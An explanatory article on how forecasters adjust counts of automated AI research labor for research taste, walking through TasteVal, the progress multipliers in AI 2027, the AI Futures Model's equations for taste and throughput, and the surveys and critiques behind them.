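# Adjusting automated research labor for research taste

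## What research taste is, and why a count of AI researchers needs adjusting for it

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from the results. Running the experiments is a separate skill. Suppose two teams at an AI company spend a month trying to make language models cheaper to train, and each runs thirty experiments. The first team spends most of them on small variations of a setting that was already close to its best value, and ends with two findings worth keeping. The second team works out beforehand which experiments could change its plans, runs only those, and ends with six. A manager who counts experiments would rate the teams equal, although the second produced three times as many useful findings.

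Researchers have long used the term "research taste" loosely. LessWrong's *Research Taste*, an index page on a web forum with many posts about AI safety, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". Forecasters of AI progress need something more precise, because they want to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research themselves. They can start with the number of copies of a model, the speed of each compared with a person, and the number of experiments they run a month, but this count doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running. Some forecasters therefore multiply it by a number for taste, and much of the forecast then depends on that number.

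### The parts of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI judgment in machine-learning research, divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results.

Choosing problems is mostly the work of senior people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the usual career at the company. A new employee fixes an export button that someone else reported as broken. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out how to approach it. The most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter.

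Once researchers have chosen a problem, they design experiments. A team that suspects cleaner training data would help still has to decide what to clean, what to compare it with, how large a model to train and what result would make it drop the idea. How the team interprets the results then determines what it believes. Suppose a change raises a model's score by one point, but repeated runs of the unchanged program differ by two points through chance. A researcher with poor taste adopts the change and builds the next month's work on it, without running it again as a researcher with good taste would.

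Design and interpretation together make up experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn measure only this, because every task in their benchmark comes with its problem already chosen. Leaving out the choice of problem matters because AI can be good at one part of taste without the others. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and beat two human researchers by a wide margin, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result is good evidence of experimental taste on one problem, but it doesn't show whether the agents would have thought of working on that problem.

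Research taste excludes implementation, meaning writing, debugging and running the code. TasteVal makes this division unusually concrete by splitting the work between two models. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published, the models must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The researcher model's first instruction is to take an equal share from each language without filtering, as a baseline for later selections, and that choice is a matter of taste. The second model, the coder, handles implementation by writing the program that assembles the text, launching the training run and reporting the results.

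The line between selecting experiments and implementing them is a little blurry in places. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) draw it much as TasteVal does, but they count monitoring experiments as implementation and expect AI coders to shut a run down early once its outcome is clear. In TasteVal, the researcher model makes that decision, so numbers from the two works rest on slightly different definitions.

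Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over implementation first, because training data for coding is plentiful and code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. If they are right, there will be a period when AI can run many experiments but is still mediocre at choosing them. An unadjusted count of AI researchers would be least accurate during that period.

### What a head count leaves out

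AI companies have begun to publish such counts. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labor for every workday of human labor. Adding the two would put total research labor at 4.1 times the human amount. But when OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. They also had to step in at least once on more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

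Estimates of Anthropic's speedup get smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the company from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speedup. These figures measure different things at different times, so the drop is only suggestive, and taste is certainly not its only cause.

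Computing power is another cause. Experiments in AI research run on expensive chips, and a researcher who writes code instantly still has to wait for the run to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that if AI made coding about 100 times faster, the AI R&D progress multiplier would be only 5, meaning that a week of work with the AI would improve AI software as much as five weeks without it. The other parts of the cycle, such as waiting for results, discussing them and deciding what to try next, become the bottleneck. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a similar guess, that making researchers work five times faster would only double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that this doubling would require far more, roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. These are all guesses, and they differ a good deal in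 size, but in each of them progress speeds up much less than labor does.

A head count of AI researchers needs two corrections. The first converts labor and computing power into experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work done in a given time. The second converts throughput into the value it produces, which depends on research taste.

### Taste times throughput

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, uses a very simple relation for the second correction:

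research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland described research effort as something like the number of quality-adjusted experiments a project can run. He said that five times better taste gives five times more value from the same experiment compute, and so five times more research effort.

For a calculation, taste needs a unit. The taste multiplier is the value obtained per unit of throughput, relative to some human baseline that the forecaster sets at 1. Imagine a human team at that baseline running 100 experiments a month, and an AI workforce running 1,000:

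| Who does the research | Experiments per month | Taste multiplier | Research effort, in baseline experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| AI with a tenth of the taste | 1,000 | 1/10 | 100 |
| AI with a third of the taste | 1,000 | 1/3 | about 333 |
| AI with equal taste | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If an AI workforce runs ten times as many experiments as human researchers but has a third of their research taste, its effective research effort is about 3.3 times theirs. If it has a tenth of their taste, its effective effort only equals theirs.

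The multiplication assumes that enough mediocre experiments add up to one good one. That seems about right for tuning a known method, but it is harder to believe for a problem on which nobody makes progress until someone has the right idea. A thousand badly chosen experiments on such a problem may be worth nothing.

Jaffe and Sherburn define the relation between experimental taste and compute in a testable way. A researcher has twice an expert's taste if it reaches the expert's score with half the computing time, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. However, their experiments run one after another on a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware, not the same time on half the hardware. Time and hardware aren't interchangeable, because a researcher with extra time can use each result to plan the next experiment, whereas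 one with extra chips can only run more experiments side by side.

Taste also differs from coding labor in that better taste gets more out of a fixed supply of experiment compute. Lifland told Filan that if taste stayed at today's level and coding labor became unlimited, the group's newer model would predict a speedup of perhaps 15 times, after which the fixed supply of compute would prevent further gains. For this reason, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the automation of coding and the automation of taste as separate stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and leaves human researchers with nothing to add. The forecasters expect any very fast improvement after that to come mainly from taste.

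### Effective compute

A forecaster also has to estimate how good an AI's taste will be at some future point, which requires a scale of AI capability. The usual scale is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains a model with ten times as much compute, using methods that need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises twentyfold. The forecaster can first describe how taste grows with effective compute, then estimate when AI will reach each level.

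Better research taste increases research effort, which raises software efficiency. Higher software efficiency means more effective compute, which produces an AI with better taste. In the AI Futures Model, whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends especially on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

That last point is a reason to distinguish research effort from progress. The original AI 2027 model assumed that doubling research speed would double the rate of software progress, which Lifland now calls a mistake. In his example, an AI that multiplied research speed by a million would still achieve very little if software were already near the limits of efficiency, but the same AI would find many easy improvements today. A taste multiplier therefore describes the quality of research effort, and how much progress that effort produces depends on what is left to discover.

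### Which humans set the baseline

A taste multiplier of 1 is meaningful only relative to a specified human baseline, usually either the median researcher at a leading AI company or the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed a few people who had worked at such companies. Their answers implied that a company staffed entirely with researchers as good as its best would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely with median researchers, from better experiment selection alone.

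If that figure is accurate, an AI whose taste equals the median researcher's has a multiplier of 1 on the median baseline and about 0.31 on the best-researcher baseline. If the AI has ten times the throughput of a human team, a month of its work equals ten months from a team with median taste or about three from a team with the best taste. Both statements are correct, but using a multiplier from one scale in a calculation built on the other introduces a threefold error.

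TasteVal uses a third baseline, the best expert attempt at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and had at least two attempt each one. The best of two or three attempts is likely to beat a typical expert's, though it may fall well short of what the best researcher in the field would do. An AI that scores 2 on this scale would therefore probably score higher than 2 against the median of the same experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Without some such rule, the baseline would rise every time the AI improved, and readers could learn little about the AI or the baseline from the multiplier.

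### Capabilities research and alignment research

The discussion so far has treated AI research as one field, but capabilities and alignment research have different goals. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, for example by finding a cheaper way to train them or better data to train them on. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and to verify that they do. Some work belongs to both, such as a TasteVal task on making models resist adversarial prompts. For the most part, the forecasting models were built to predict capabilities, and their taste multipliers describe capabilities research.

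A high multiplier in one kind of research may or may not carry over to another. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and gives this as one of its reasons for building one. In the same document, it warns that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

The question matters because many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI to do much of the alignment research, and on having time for it. In the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, the leading company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, with only a few months' lead over its Chinese rival. The method works, but the company has too little time to be sure of it. Lifland told Filan that the forecasters tried to write an ending that turned out well even if two or three months of slowing down were not enough to solve alignment, but found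 none that seemed realistic.

A few months is little time for human researchers, but AI researchers could get a lot or a little done in it, depending on their research taste. If they have ten times a human team's throughput, three calendar months produce about thirty months of human-quality alignment work when their taste equals the humans', and about ten when it is a third as good. Taste in capabilities research also matters, because it helps determine how soon the AI becomes too capable for its developers to manage. An AI with excellent taste in capabilities research and poor taste in alignment research would reach that point quickly, with little alignment work done.

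The estimate therefore requires the AI's taste multiplier in each field, measured against comparable human baselines. It also requires the taste lag, which is the time between AI reaching a given taste multiplier in capabilities research and reaching the same one in alignment research. If AI matched the median capabilities researcher in January and the median alignment researcher in July, the lag at that level would be six months. A lag of that length matters more when taste is growing faster. If the AI's taste multiplier doubled every six months in both fields, it would always be half as large in alignment as in capabilities.

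## Estimating taste by asking researchers: the multipliers in AI 2027

The easiest way to quantify research taste is to ask researchers how much it matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this for their April 2025 takeoff forecast, which estimates how long AI would take to get from mastering coding to superintelligence. They assumed that AI masters coding in March 2027 and that the company building it gets no more training compute after that, so further progress has to come from better software. Their median estimate was about a year.

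Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over implementation before experiment selection, so the forecast begins with an AI that excels at coding but not yet at choosing experiments. They gave a 30% chance that going from that AI to one that is an excellent researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, for instance because research is much harder to grade than code.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding would already match the best human researchers at everything else, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. In its central case, the AI would have the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company's staff, but its labor would probably still be worth more than the median researcher's because its stronger engineering would make up for its weaker taste.

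### Four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | AI R&D progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder at 30 times the speed, with 30 agents for every human researcher | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best researcher at the whole job, with the same speed and numbers | 25 | 19 years |
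| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

To predict when the company would reach the next milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long its human researchers would need without AI help, then divided by the multiplier. Four years of human work at five times the speed would take almost ten months, but the multiplier rises toward 25 along the way, which cuts the time to about five months. Their simulation, which included a 15% chance that no further work would be needed, gave a median of 0.3 years, a little under four months.

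The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 includes almost no research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much faster research would go if coding took negligible time. The company could then put all its experiment compute behind one project at a time (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs and unwatched runs (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). They also applied a small reduction because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. They noted that they had left out any help the coder might give with choosing experiments. Taste enters the forecast at the next milestone, which by definition requires the AI to match the best researcher.

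### Eight friends and two imaginary companies

The figure of 3.25 for the gap in taste between an all-best and an all-median company comes from eight friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters asked them how much faster research would go at the all-best company. The forecasters had guessed a factor of 4 beforehand. With engineering included, the median answer was 6.25. Dividing that by 3.25 leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering, so the respondents seem to have attributed more of the gap to taste than to engineering.

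A real company already employs its best researchers, so replacing the rest with people as good as the best would give a speedup of less than 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the change would capture half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root, and got 2.5. This is a guess about how companies work as much as about taste. If the best researchers already choose most of the important experiments, little of the gap remains, and 2.5 is too high.

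The factor of 2.5 covers engineering as well as taste. Taking the same square root of the taste-only answer gives 1.8. So going from the company's present taste to the best taste among its staff contributes less than a factor of 2 to the multiplier of 25, and most of the rest comes from speed and numbers.

### How 30 times the speed became 7

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the multiplier of 25 from a simpler case, in which a digital copy working 30 times faster replaces each employee. The company's chips don't get faster, so for each month of work a copy experiences, it has a thirtieth of the compute the employee had. The forecasters therefore needed to know how much researchers slow down when they have less compute.

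The AI 2027 forecasters had two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people answered a question about having ten times more compute, and the median answer was a speedup between 1.2 and 2, toward the upper end. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median of only 1.18 for the same question. The Slack poll also asked about losing 90% of one's compute, which is closer to what the forecast needed. The median answer was that work would go at 0.6 times its present pace, with answers ranging from 0.2 to 1. The answer of 1 came from a respondent who expected theoretical research to continue at the same pace and empirical research to go half as fast, and the forecasters counted these as two data points.

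Researchers at the frontier depend more on compute than these six did, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. No poll produced that number. They then extended it from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one by assuming that each further tenfold cut multiplies the pace by 0.4 again:

pace with 1/30 of the compute = 0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

AI 2027 gives the result as 0.22, and 30 × 0.22 is roughly 7. The formula gives 0.26, which would make the speedup 7.7. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 0.4. The speedup would be 14 with the safety researchers' unadjusted 0.6, and less than 3 with the lowest answer in the poll, 0.2.

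The polls also give some reason to doubt the formula's shape. For the six safety researchers, ten times more compute meant a gain by a factor of 1.18, but losing 90% of their compute meant a loss by a factor of about 1.7. Compute seems to matter more as it gets scarcer. If that continues, a thirtyfold cut hurts more than the formula implies, and 7 is too high. Lifland instead thought the number should be about 10, because AI researchers don't sleep, while Kokotajlo preferred to keep 7.

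### From 7 to 25

| Step | Factor (90% interval) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster with the same compute | 7 | 7 |
| The company has 30 times as many researchers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | about 53 |
| The researchers are less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 | about 26 |

Thirty times as many researchers add only a factor of 3 because they still share the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 3 by listing what the extra researchers could do: watch every run and stop it once the next experiment looks more valuable, think much more about each design, debate what the results mean, and pursue work that needs little compute, such as theory. Several of these activities involve taste, so a forecaster who treated the 25 as pure throughput and then applied a taste multiplier would count them twice.

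The last step is a penalty for having mostly copies of one AI, because the copies would share weaknesses that a group of different people would catch. Kokotajlo and Lifland called the size of this penalty a wild guess. The penalty roughly halves the estimate, to 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the same number a second way, using interviews. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports how five current or former employees of leading AI companies responded to a similar scenario in March 2024. In it, each employee would get 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. One interviewee thought that three years of AI progress would then take two, and another thought that sixty years would take three. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarized the five answers as a speedup of about 5. They doubled it, because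 about half of AI progress comes from training compute and they wanted software progress alone, then multiplied by 2.5 for competence to get 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two routes converged, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both routes use the same 2.5 from the same eight friends. The second route also leaves out the diversity penalty, although its starting point, a company with copies of every employee, has as much diversity to lose. With the penalty, it would give about 12.

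### Why the factor-by-factor estimate gave 417

Kokotajlo and Lifland first tried to estimate this multiplier the way they had estimated the coder's, by listing everything a superhuman AI researcher would improve and multiplying the gains. They started with the coder's 5 and multiplied it by gains from moving compute between projects, debugging designs, stopping runs early, shrinking experiments and making them more elaborate. They also included two factors for better taste, 2 to 8 from more thinking and 1.5 to 5 from higher-quality thinking. The geometric midpoints of these two factors multiply to about 11. After a penalty for lost diversity, the overall estimate was 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900.

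They set this aside because it felt too high, and the Forethought interviews support that judgment. The interviewers also asked about separate sources of speedup, such as experiments without bugs and better-designed experiments. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these answers, they got an average of about 14, nearly three times the overall speedup the same people gave when asked directly. One likely reason is that the factors overlap. If a team with good taste never runs a pointless experiment, it can't also save compute by stopping that experiment early.

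The forecast kept the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same kind of list. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the method's implausible result for the AI researcher was a reason to lower the coder's multiplier too. If multiplying factors inflated both estimates about threefold, the coder's multiplier would be nearer 2 than 5, and the start of the takeoff would be slower.

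### Taste beyond the human range

The step from 25 to 250 depends entirely on taste. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median, so the step covers two jumps of that size. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the taste-only answer of 3.25 for each jump, because they expected engineering to matter little by then. Together the two jumps give a factor of 10.6, which they rounded to 10. For superintelligence, they estimated another 1.25 of these tenfold steps, which would multiply progress by about 18, and lowered this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns.

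Squaring the survey answer magnifies any error in it. The superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier would be 100 if the median friend had said 2, and 625 if they had said 5. Either answer would be reasonable, because the friends had to imagine a company that has never existed.

The forecast also requires that AI research taste can far exceed that of the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at experiment selection alone. They saw no sign of returns flattening out at the top of the human range. They reasoned that the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the company's best researchers have about 3 times the taste of its median. A distribution with such a long tail probably doesn't end at the best person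 alive today. They speculated that the population of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best, and that AI designs could go further than any human brain. They compared estimating the limit to being a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

AI 2027 uses this headroom to answer the common objection that research can't go more than ten times faster if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time. That limit applies only to doing the same experiments more quickly. A researcher who chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable makes ten times the progress, even if each experiment takes as long as before.

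Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much researchers' choice of experiments could improve. When asked how much AI copies would gain by thinking longer about experiment design, two guessed about 10 to 15% for the experimental part of a project, and two guessed at least a doubling, with an upper end of 4 or 5 times. One interviewee argued that many people already select experiments well and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it. Another thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that better researchers would find more of these.

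Much of the case for 1,000x depends on this disagreement. If one experiment in twenty yields something useful, and the useful ones are about equally valuable, perfect selection from that pool would improve results only twentyfold. For a thousandfold improvement, either a few experiments must be worth thousands of ordinary ones and a good enough researcher must be able to recognize them in advance, or the AI must think of experiments no human would have proposed. Both are possible, but we can't determine the size of either effect from a survey about the gap between median and excellent employees.

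### How much the surveys can support

The eight respondents were friends of the forecasters, and probably more likely than most of their colleagues to share the forecasters' outlook. Forethought gives a similar warning about its five interviewees. The interviewers found them through their own professional networks and think they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland also had some evidence from outside the surveys, since AI companies pay their top researchers far more than the rest. That supports a large gap between researchers but doesn't show how much of it is due to taste.

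People may also be poor judges of research speed, even in situations they know. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the forecasters' successor model, cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance was speeding them up. The survey respondents had a harder task because they had to judge the speedup at a company where they had never worked.

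Kokotajlo and Lifland said they lacked time to model uncertainty over the progress multipliers, so their simulation treats 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 as known. The wide ranges around their forecast dates reflect uncertainty over the other input, the years that humans would need on their own, but not over the multipliers. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

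Lifland has since called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, released in August 2026, he said that it was hard even to know how to ask about them, and that he had roughly extrapolated some of Kokotajlo's ideas to further milestones. The estimate of 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher shows how fragile such an extrapolation can be. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that automating the median researcher takes 10 years of human research and matching the best takes 5 more, so total research has to grow by half. Reaching the superintelligent researcher takes two more jumps of that size, which multiply the 15 years by 1.5 twice, to about 34, leaving 19 years to go. If the first jump took 10 years instead of 5, the 19 years would become 60. Their 80% interval for this gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

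Lifland's estimate of the takeoff's length has also increased. He told AXRP that his median was now two years from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, with perhaps a one-in-five chance of more than ten. This is only loosely comparable with the original one year, because an Automated Coder is a weaker milestone than a superhuman coder. The interview predates AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update changes when the takeoff would start but not the taste estimates.

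The survey measured how much taste varies among people, but not how good any AI's taste is or how fast it improves as models become more capable. The forecast therefore defines its milestones in human terms and relies on guesses about when AI will reach them. Lifland told AXRP that the speed at which AI improves at taste is the most important parameter for a fast takeoff, and that it "hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". The successor model makes that speed an explicit parameter and estimates it from how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills.

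## Putting taste into an equation: the AI Futures Model

AI 2027 gave each milestone a fixed progress multiplier. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner released in December 2025, calculates research speed continuously. It estimates how much experimental work an AI company can do, multiplies this by the average taste of the company's human and AI researchers, and converts the result into more efficient software. That software improves the AI's coding and research taste, and the calculation repeats. The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values to get a range of results. Some of the values come from data, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

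An earlier model by Davidson and Houlden judged whether AI could keep speeding up its own development mainly by looking at how quickly AI systems have become more efficient at reaching the same performance. The AI Futures forecasters estimated research taste instead, although it is much harder to measure than efficiency.

### Experiment throughput

The model divides coding into many tasks and assumes that AI can automate a growing share of them as effective compute rises. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a company that has automated nine tenths of its coding still has to wait for people to do the last tenth.

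Adding labor and compute brings diminishing returns. The model takes roughly the square root of coding labor, so four times as much labor counts as twice as much. It raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so ten times as much compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. It then combines the two adjusted quantities:

throughput = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a determines how much compute matters relative to labor. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can achieve.

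Lifland's estimate that unlimited coding labor would speed up research about 15 times helps to fix the weight. If today's labor and compute both equal 1, the formula reproduces his estimate when a is about 0.66. It then gives these results:

| Change from today | Throughput multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10 times the coding labor | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times the coding labor | 2.7 |
| 10 times the experiment compute | 2.6 |
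| 10 times both | 4.0 |
| Unlimited coding labor | 15 |

So a thousand times as much coding labor is worth about as much as ten times the experiment compute. The ceiling of 15 is very uncertain, and the forecasters' 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201. At the low end, automating all coding would only double the pace of research.

### Human taste and AI taste

The model assumes that taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste multiplier of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a group of a thousand, has 3.7. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53. A researcher one standard deviation below the median has a multiplier of 1/1.53, or about 0.65.

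The model places AI on the same scale. One parameter sets the AI's taste when it becomes an Automated Coder. Another, the taste slope, sets how many standard deviations the AI gains as effective compute grows. Since standard deviations rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and each one multiplies taste by the same factor, AI taste is a power of effective compute:

AI taste ∝ (effective compute)^m

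The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. If m is 0.5, quadrupling effective compute doubles the AI's taste.

Descriptions of the model differ on the units of the taste slope. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarized the equations after visiting the forecasters, gives it in standard deviations per doubling of effective compute. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which adapts the model, gives it in standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. The difference is large because effective compute doubles several times a year.

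The yearly unit fits the model's forecasts much better. Lifland's slope was originally 2.1, and ronbodkin reports that the model projects computing power to grow about 180% a year, or one and a half doublings. If the AI gained 2.1 standard deviations per doubling, a year of hardware growth alone would take it from the median researcher to the best one. That is hard to reconcile with the median simulation using Lifland's parameters, which takes five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. The calculations below therefore use the yearly unit, counting one calendar year as two when progress runs at twice the 2025 pace.

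Kwa found that the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to this slope. It also depends on the taste of the first Automated Coder, the spread of taste among humans, and how much a shortage of experiment compute hinders research. Unfavorable values of these could make the takeoff last more than six and a half years.

### What happens when AI is better than some of the staff

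In the model, AI takes over from each human researcher whose taste it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average over everyone's position. Consider a company with three researchers whose taste multipliers are 0.65, 1 and 1.53:

| AI's taste | Taste applied in the three positions | Company average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65, 1, 1.53 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 1, 1.53 | 1.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.53 | 1.31 |
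| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |

An AI with a multiplier of 0.5 adds nothing, because even the weakest researcher has better taste. At 0.8 it replaces that researcher, but this barely raises the average. Once it surpasses all three, any further improvement in its taste improves the whole company's taste by the same proportion.

A large company follows the same pattern. Under the model's distribution of human taste, average taste is about 1.09 before AI helps, slightly above the median because the best researchers pull it up. An AI at the 25th percentile raises this average by 4%, and one at the median raises it by 12%. An AI that matches the best researcher raises it more than threefold. An AI's taste can therefore improve a great deal before the company's overall pace increases much.

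The taste multiplier to use in a calculation of research labor depends on how the company uses AI. It should be the company's average if AI is used only where it has better taste than the human in charge, and the AI's own multiplier if AI does all the research. An AI with a multiplier of 0.8 raises the three-person company's average to 1.11, but a team made up only of its copies has a multiplier of 0.8.

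### When better taste is enough to make progress accelerate

The model converts research effort, the product of taste and throughput, into progress with a formula that economists use for research in which ideas become harder to find:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 2^β times as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. With β at 0.4, that is about 1.3 times as much.

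Now suppose that AI has surpassed every human researcher, and that neither the company's throughput nor its training compute grows any further. Only taste can then raise research effort. With training compute fixed, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles effective compute, and AI taste rises by m doublings. Putting this into the formula gives:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

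If m is greater than β, each improvement in software raises the AI's taste more than enough to offset the increased difficulty. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, which is called the taste-only singularity. If m is less than β, each doubling takes longer. If they are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate.

A small difference between m and β can greatly change the pace of progress. Suppose β is 0.4 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. The eleventh doubling then takes about three weeks if m is 0.6, but a year if m is 0.2. In the accelerating case, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which can't happen, so the model includes limits on how good software and taste can get.

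Lifland's original parameters gave a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. A takeoff can be quick without one, since the company may keep adding computing power and the AI may need little further improvement to reach superintelligence. With his parameters, the December version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% to account for things the model leaves out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives two main reasons for the increase. AI might also speed up chip design and production, and a company with abundant AI labor could move into research that needs less compute.

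### Kwa's objections

Kwa doubted that an average captures what the best researchers contribute. In the model, the top 0.3% of researchers account for only about 1% of the company's total taste, even though they may decide what hundreds of others work on.

Suppose the best researcher in the three-person company sets the direction and therefore gets two thirds of the weight, while the other two split the rest. The company's taste is then about 1.3 before AI helps. An AI with a multiplier of 1.2 raises it by 10%, compared with 24% under equal weights. AI would contribute less until it could replace the person in charge, and then its contribution would jump.

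Lifland agreed that a simple average was unsatisfactory. He said the smallest fix would be a different way of combining individual tastes, which the forecasters had planned but hadn't finished in time. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each human and AI controls, which he thought would be complicated. He also noted that the model ignores complementarity between human and AI taste. If a person and an AI tend to catch each other's mistakes, they may choose better experiments together than either would alone, and the AI could be useful before its taste surpassed anyone's. This error is in the opposite direction from the one Kwa identified, and nobody has estimated the size of either.

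Kwa's other main objection is about taste far above the human range. The model implies that someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas roughly 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and Kwa had no idea whether that was true. Nine standard deviations is about three times the best human's distance from the median, which is roughly the level of the superintelligent AI researcher. The best researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median's, so taste at that level is 3.7³ (about 51) times the median researcher's and about 14 times the best researcher's.

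Lifland replied that taste grows more slowly than an exponential in practice because the model limits it, and that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. As a rough check, he cited a survey of 12 people. If taste is exponential in standard deviations, each standard deviation should multiply taste by the same factor near the top of the range as lower down. The forecasters compared the gain per standard deviation in two ranges, from the 90th percentile to the top and from the median to the top. The median ratio of the first to the second was 1.01 if respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

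Both ratios are close to 1, so the survey gives some support for the exponential within the human range, though it is based on only 12 opinions. The survey doesn't bear on Kwa's question about nine standard deviations, because the best of 1,000 researchers is only about three standard deviations above the median. Lifland said to take the results with "a huge grain of salt".

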